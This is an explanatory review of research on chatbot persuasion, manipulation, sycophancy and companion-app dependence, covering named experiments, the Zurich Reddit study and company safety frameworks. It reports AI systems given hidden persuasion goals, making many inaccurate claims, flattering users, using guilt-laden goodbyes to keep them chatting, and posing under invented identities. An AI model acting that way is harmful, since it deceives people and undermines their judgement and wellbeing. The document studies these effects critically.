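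Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 60 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the second. The effect is 9 points, because the second group moved by 1 point without hearing any argument. If the gap between the groups is 4 points a month later, a little under half of the effect has lasted. The later figure usually matters more, since people tend to vote or change their pension some time after the conversation.

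### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Unlike ordinary persuasion, manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that manipulation always wrongs the person, even if it fails. It causes a further harm if it succeeds and the new belief or choice is against the person's interests.

An accurate but one-sided argument can be hard to classify as ordinary persuasion or manipulation. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a plan to build a new school, and it gives six true arguments in favour but leaves out that two other schools would close. This would be ordinary persuasion if she had asked for the best case for the plan, but manipulation if she had asked for an overview and the company had secretly told the chatbot to win support, because the answer would hide that goal and mislead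 her about the evidence. Researchers may therefore need the chatbot's instructions and the user's request, as well as its answers, to classify a conversation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across all combinations of model and method was 9.4 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

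| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information had only a small effect, which eases the common fear that chatbots will win people over by tailoring arguments to their personalities. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differed in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Extra training for persuasion also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so restrictions at the largest companies would not stop everyone from building persuasive models.

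The most persuasive models made many claims in their answers, and many were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The number of inaccurate claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training made models more accurate without making them noticeably less persuasive, so developers may be able to reduce false claims without losing much persuasiveness.

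In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length and compared it with debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, so their own suspicion gives them little protection.

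AI also changed how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. About ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

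### Voters in three countries

Chatbots have shifted opinions about candidates in real elections, which should be harder to move than opinions about obscure policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country's election. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

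These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. But participants had agreed to listen and, as Nature Asia points out, knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to be truthful, so a voter who heard both chatbots might not have heard equally reliable arguments.

### Testing for manipulation

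Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Another had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

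The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started out opposed to the model's or the cards' position.

| Subject | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Because the cards were persuasive too, these comparisons measure what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. The effects would probably be larger compared with no persuasion at all. The health result may partly reflect the control group's material, since the health cards were written as user reviews and were unusually convincing.

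The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30% of its answers about policy, compared with 9% for the version not told to, but the two changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's views. Counting such tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how many people a model will influence. The counts are also uncertain, because a language model did the counting and agreed with human judgements on only 57% of difficult cases.

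The influence extended to small sums of money. In the finance studies, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative version staked some of a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Nobody suffered a real loss, because the funds were fictitious and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The researchers chose at random which fund to promote, so people could have switched to either the safer or the riskier one. The results therefore measure influence but don't show whether the new choice was worse for the person.

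### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI persuasion can also help people. A review found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials (cited in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand still found a reduction two months later.

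A chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory, so the benefit depends on who instructs it, how accurate it is, and what it replaces. For example, a voter who talks to a chatbot instead of reading a misleading campaign leaflet may end up better informed, even if some of the chatbot's claims are wrong.

### From the laboratory to the electorate

Because most of these experiments use forced exposure, researchers who want to estimate the effect on a population also need to know how many people would have such a conversation in ordinary life and how much of the effect would last:

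change in the average = immediate effect × share of voters reached × share of the effect that persists

If the immediate effect is 4 points, the reach is 5% of voters and half of the effect persists, the average opinion moves by 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. These inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

| Immediate effect | Voters reached | Effect that persists | Change in the average |
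|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| 4 points | 1% | 50% | 0.02 points |
| 4 points | 5% | 15% | 0.03 points |
| 10 points | 5% | 50% | 0.25 points |
| 10 points | 30% | 50% | 1.5 points |

The most uncertain input is reach, the share of voters who discuss a given issue with a persuasive chatbot. It could be anywhere from nearly zero to a third, whereas the immediate effects in the large experiments mostly differ by a factor of three or four. The results are points on an opinion scale, so they don't translate directly into votes. The calculation also assumes that the people reached are as persuadable as the participants, and that no rival chatbot shifts their opinions back.

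Velez and colleagues measured reach and persuasion together by building their own chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they gave a random group a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks later, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. Another group had one conversation in which the chatbot argued openly, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated effects were 1 percentage point for the hidden arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

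Limited exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Adjusting for who received the arguments doubles the effect to 0.068, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

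Timing probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of many of the hidden arguments had days or weeks to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hidden argument in the previous 24 hours, the effect was about 0.1, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

Users in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing more customers. But participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasion, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. A determined company might therefore persuade people more effectively, and even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

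### What AI persuasion costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. On tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points after five weeks. However, a campaign without its own popular chatbot has to pay to get people into a conversation.

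They then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. Each conversation cost $3.68, so at 5 extra supporters per 100 conversations, one persuaded voter cost about $74. Recruiting through Prolific lowered this to $48. They estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, based on YouTube adverts at 5 cents a view.

AI looks cheaper than adverts mainly because the researchers assumed that adverts would keep only 1% of their laboratory effect in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. If both kept 14%, the experts' median guess for adverts, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with adverts and roughly $340 to $530 with chatbots. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that AI makes campaigning cheaper.

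AI persuasion is also hard to scale because few people choose to chat. Chen and colleagues ran an advert on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. They estimate that showing the advert to half of all American adults would produce about 57,000 votes, even if the chats were as persuasive as in the laboratory.

These costs don't apply to a company whose chatbot people already use, but such a company is limited by how often politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, not users, so the share of users who discussed politics over a whole campaign may be higher.

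### Why field experiments are rare

Telling people that a chatbot may try to change their vote may make them resist it, but if they aren't told, they haven't agreed to take part. Researchers can sometimes hide the exact purpose and explain it afterwards, as Akbulut and colleagues did. This is harder to justify in a real election, because the explanation may come too late or may not undo the effect. Only OpenAI and Google can randomly change how ChatGPT and Gemini answer ordinary users, and they have little reason to run a political experiment that would cause a scandal.

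Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid these limits by experimenting on Reddit users without telling them. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

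The researchers argued that paid participants who know they are being watched may not behave as people do elsewhere. That is a weakness of laboratory studies, but it doesn't justify what they did. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Forum members had agreed to have their views challenged, but not to take part in research or to confide in an invented victim.

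The university initially stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. The university then said the researchers would not publish the results, and that its ethics committee would apply stricter rules and consult online communities before such studies (Live Science).

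The 137 deltas are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is. Interpreting them requires knowing how often comparable human comments earned one, and people who post on this forum are unusually open to changing their minds. The invented identities also make it impossible to tell whether the arguments or the life stories persuaded people. A better study would ask forum members in advance to accept that some replies over the next six months might come from AI, and tell them afterward which ones did. Members would still be somewhat suspicious, but this would probably fade over time.

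### Persuasion in companies' safety policies

OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting on their own. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as the influence operations it reports.

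In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), one critic called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. An anonymous safety researcher defended the change to Fortune, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than something like help with a chemical weapon. Little was lost by dropping OpenAI's earlier tests, since Chen and colleagues note that they relied mainly on how persuasive raters found a message, which seldom predicts whether it changes minds.

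The defence is right about testing before release, because the effect depends heavily on how people use the product. But that is a reason to measure persuasion after release, which terms of service don't do. Terms of service also don't protect users if the company itself is steering them.

Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the same four, which is probably why OpenAI included manipulation. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its main framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

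In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's change that year by adding a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and tracks it with studies like those by Akbulut and colleagues. The April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework kept the threshold. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

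DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, so its threshold is better suited to a propagandist using a powerful model than to a popular assistant that leans slightly to one side. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could watch for this kind of lean by regularly sending chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. Like other tests from new accounts, these audits could miss arguments that a chatbot makes only to users it has a lot of information about.

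## Finding out whether AI companions and chatbots foster dependence

Some people use companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai for company, and many use general-purpose chatbots the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support, mostly through general-purpose chatbots, and 4% did so every day.

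### From heavy use to addiction

People often use "addicted" for anything from a long session to an illness. Each of the following conditions needs its own test.

| Condition | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time or messages | Usage logs |
| Habit | Use out of routine more than for a reason | Whether people carry on after the reason has gone, such as the end of a paid study |
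| Emotional attachment | A bond that makes parting unpleasant | Sadness when conversations end, or a wish to say goodbye |
| Dependence | A felt need for the chatbot, which can outlast any enjoyment of it | Questions about distress without it, and repeated ratings of liking and wanting |
| Addiction | Loss of control, with use continuing despite serious harm | A clinical interview about failed attempts to stop and damage to health, work or relationships |

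Time spent with a chatbot may not reflect attachment to it, since a programmer who uses one for six hours a day may feel none, and someone who talks to a companion for ten minutes may be very upset if it disappears. Chatbot use also becomes a habit less automatically than the word "addictive" implies. In the three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

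"AI addiction" is not a settled diagnosis. Researchers mostly borrow their questionnaire items from studies of other technologies or of relationships between people, and a high score is not a clinical finding. Time spent on a product and preoccupation with it are also weaker evidence of dependence when people need that product for their jobs. Kirk and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how the clinical signs of dependence on drugs or gambling compare with what happens to users of AI.

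Some people describe themselves as addicted to chatbots. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 830 Reddit posts on the subject as part of *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a larger study of Character.ai. Such posts can suggest which symptoms to ask about, but they can't show how common addiction is, because they come from people who joined a forum about it.

### When someone feels better and sees fewer people

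Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening. After six months he feels less lonely, but he has stopped going to his weekly card game. Researchers would find a benefit if they gave him a loneliness questionnaire, but a harm if they counted his social contacts.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from *Living with AI Companions*, which followed Character.ai users for about a year. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for time spent with people, chatbot use was not significantly linked to well-being.

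The chain is weak, though. Multiplying its two links (−0.17 and about 0.14) gives a difference of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. The study also measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show whether the app replaced the widower's card game or the game ended first. If it ended because his friends had died or moved away, the app wouldn't have reduced his social contact.

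A researcher should count his relief as a real benefit, even though it came from a machine. But the lost contact matters too, because his friends might notice if he were ill, and the company could change or close the app. It would help to ask whether he would rather be at the card game, and to follow him long enough to see whether the relief lasts. If he wants to go but keeps staying in to chat, the app is prolonging his use beyond what he would choose on reflection.

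### Human-like warmth and memory

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested whether people become more attached to a model with a friendlier personality. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model warm, jokey and ready to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Unlike a written instruction, the vector can be set to a precise strength, and users can't easily undo its effect through conversation.

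The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to one of five doses. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, since the warmest version put some people off. Attachment peaked at a warmth level of 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

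At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, but the difference suggests that the goodbyes were more than ordinary politeness.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and worry when wanting grows as liking fades. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, but about 25% would have shown it if each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen at random. Comparing people given warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For people who also discussed emotional topics,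 it was one more person for every 11.

These findings don't amount to addiction. The trial measured wanting as sadness at the end of a conversation, and much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so it is very unlikely to cause a large average harm or benefit within a month. However, every participant talked to some version of the chatbot, so the trial provides much less evidence about the effect of having one at all.

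People clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but surprisingly, it did not make the chatbot more engaging or change their well-being. Four weeks of short chats give a model little to remember, so the result may not apply to someone who has confided in the same companion for years.

Notifications need a separate test because they bring people back after they have left. A company could turn them off for a random half of its users and compare how often each half returned. It could also count how many people turned them back on, which would show whether users wanted them.

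### Sycophancy

A chatbot that always takes the user's side may also be hard to give up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected only such disputes, but 51% is still high.

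They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic model, about as agreeable as leading commercial ones, or one that expressed disapproval of what the person had done.

People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

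The paper's title uses "dependence" to mean that stated intention together with greater trust. This is a reason for concern, but people had only one conversation, and the researchers didn't check whether they came back. The experiment also had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from people giving way to a disapproving chatbot. The result may therefore overstate the effect of flattery compared with balanced advice. However, the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

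The sycophantic advice was no more influential when its tone was friendlier or when people were told it came from a person instead of an AI system. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by making the chatbot sound more like a machine, and labeling it as AI is unlikely to help much.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to remove sycophancy, because users rated the flattering answers as better. A company that trains its models on users' immediate ratings will tend to reward flattery even if nobody there intends to make the product addictive.

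### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to end a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

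Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never replied manipulatively, so a companion app can evidently operate without doing so.

The paper calls these "real farewells", but no real users were involved, so the figures describe how the apps behave and not how often people encounter manipulative replies. In two sets of real conversations with AI companions, about 12% included a goodbye. If 37% of those goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, about 4% of all conversations would include one. Heavy users would probably see more of them, because goodbyes were much more common in long conversations.

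To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received a randomly chosen reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
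|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Many were simply being polite, including one participant who told the chatbot to take care of itself. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves.

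The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times must refer to messages, which started from an average of only 0.2. The most effective reply added 82 seconds. If that happened once a day and never lost its effect, it would take about eight hours of a user's time a year. The trick is unwelcome, but on its own it is far from dependence, and the researchers did not test whether it made people return the next day.

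The last column is more worrying. Clingy and threatening replies made people want to quit, so a company has a reason to remove them. The hint kept people longest and put nobody off, so complaints and cancellations would not reveal it, but automated test accounts would.

Responsibility for such replies is less clear on apps where users write the characters. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 character descriptions from Character.ai and found many romantic stories in which the character has power over the user. A possessive mafia boss who refuses to let someone leave, for example, may be following a script that a user wrote. The refusal could still prolong use, but a fair audit would compare such characters with neutral ones before blaming the company's design.

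### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known trial of chatbots and well-being, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

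The clearest randomised result is that an engaging voice prolonged use by about 40% compared with text. People spent 6.2 minutes a day chatting with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. The difference appeared even though most participants did only a little more than the study required.

The results for well-being are harder to interpret, and the differences were all tiny. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people using either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those using text. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their own.

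Adjusting for time also undermines the randomisation, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. If an engaging voice harms people only by keeping them online longer, comparing people who spent the same number of minutes would hide that harm. It would also match average voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have been needier from the start. To find the total effect of each version, researchers should compare everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to the other versions, however long they chatted.

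The most quoted finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The researchers did not assign how long anyone would chat, so this is only a correlation, and people who became lonely may have turned to ChatGPT more. The same problem affects the finding that the apparent advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users.

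Over the month, participants on average became very slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, as the widower did. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the weather could explain both changes. It also didn't measure dependence until participants had used the chatbot for a week, so it would have missed anyone who became attached within days. The average dependence score after that first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

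### What ChatGPT's own users do

In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for similar patterns among ordinary users. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to check for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language. They also surveyed 4,076 users and compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users.

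Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users were somewhat more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of them felt that way.

The two studies also show that usage data alone can be misleading. Among ordinary users, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations contained the most. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so someone with only the usage logs might have concluded that voice made conversations more emotional.

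### Do chatbots make people more or less lonely?

Some studies have found that AI companions help. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which talking to a companion eased loneliness because people felt heard. One dataset from that work covers 314 people who chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week. But the three-week comparison with word games found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

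These results are compatible if the relief is real but short. In the AISI trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and there was no detectable effect on their emotional health after a month. Measuring mood straight after a chat would then show a benefit that a monthly questionnaire misses. Even an hour's relief may be valuable to someone having a terrible night.

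In the newest trial, from 2026, Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services for people who already used ChatGPT, mostly for practical tasks. Compared with those who gave up AI for a day, people who gave it up for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. They spent about as much time working as before. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT.

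If this is right, a chatbot can reduce contact with other people without acting as a companion. The effect was larger among people who had held an account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used the chatbot, which is another reason not to treat heavy use as a measure of harm.

But participants knew that they had given up AI, and may have expected to become more sociable. Their reports of their own behaviour were also not entirely reliable. Two weeks after the trial, those who had given up AI for longer said they were using it much less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The trial also took only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded the people a study of dependence most needs, those who couldn't bear to stop.

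### Delusions linked to chatbots

News reports have linked chatbots to delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite strong evidence against them. Sycophancy is a plausible cause. If someone believes the neighbours are sending coded messages, a sycophantic chatbot may help the person interpret them, while a friend would probably object. Cheng and colleagues showed that agreement makes people surer of themselves in ordinary quarrels, but they did not study psychotic illness.

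A detailed case report can be valuable if the patient has kept the conversations. A doctor can see whether the patient's belief appeared before the first message about it, who introduced it, and whether the chatbot questioned it or added to it. A patient's recovery after giving up the chatbot is harder to interpret, because treatment often starts at the same time.

As with suicide, case reports cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, because many people who would have become psychotic anyway also use chatbots. OpenAI's figures on users in distress have the same limitation.

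Health records cover far more people and can show whether diagnoses are rising, but they seldom mention chatbot use. Those mentions could become more common even if cases did not, because doctors who have read about the problem will ask about it more often. A search for "ChatGPT" would also find patients who had used it to look up their medicines.

A better study would link health records with conversations that patients agree to donate. Researchers could compare each patient's chats in the weeks before the illness with their chats from a year earlier. Even then, an increase in chatting would not prove much, because someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly and talk to a chatbot all night. The order of events within the conversations would be stronger evidence, particularly if the chatbot kept introducing new ideas that the patient then adopted.

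The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 could serve as another test, because everyone who used that model got the update at about the same time. Hospitals could check whether admissions for psychosis rose among ChatGPT users soon after the update and fell once OpenAI had withdrawn it. This would detect only a fast and fairly large effect.

### Lawsuits and rules

Character.ai faces lawsuits over addictive design, and OpenAI faces one over a teenager's suicide. Cheng and colleagues cite the OpenAI lawsuit among cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm. Allegations like these combine three claims that need different evidence: that a feature prolonged use, that the company knew, and that the longer use contributed to the injury.

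Internal documents could resolve the first two claims better than any outside study. If a company tried a more affectionate character on half its users, its records should show how much longer those users stayed and whether staff discussed the risks. Users' conversations with the chatbot are more relevant to the third claim. A settlement would leave all three undecided, because the company would pay without a court ruling on what caused the injury.

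Kieserman and colleagues report that the FTC is investigating several companion platforms, and that Character.ai said in October 2025 that it intended to ban users under 18. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services cover mental health and how long people use the services. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only two papers on addiction at leading AI conferences. They argue that regulation is necessary because companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to log off.

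Counting how many companies comply with such rules would not show whether the rules work. An age limit allows an unusually good test, because people a few months under 18 are much like people a few months over it, except that only the older ones may use the app. Researchers could survey both groups about loneliness, sleep, self-harm and time with friends, before and after the ban. A sudden difference at the 18th birthday that did not exist before the ban would probably be its effect.

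They would also have to ask which other chatbots people used. If most 17-year-olds lied about their age or moved to a less careful app, the ban could look successful in Character.ai's own figures while protecting hardly anyone. If some of them had relied on a companion for support and found nothing to replace it, the survey might show that the ban had made them worse off.

A rule requiring reminders to take a break would be easier to test. Companies could introduce the reminders for a random half of adult users first, then compare the two groups' sleep and time with other people as well as their minutes online. Minutes online aren't enough because a company's logs would show less use when someone switched to another company's chatbot at midnight, even though that person would be just as tired in the morning.
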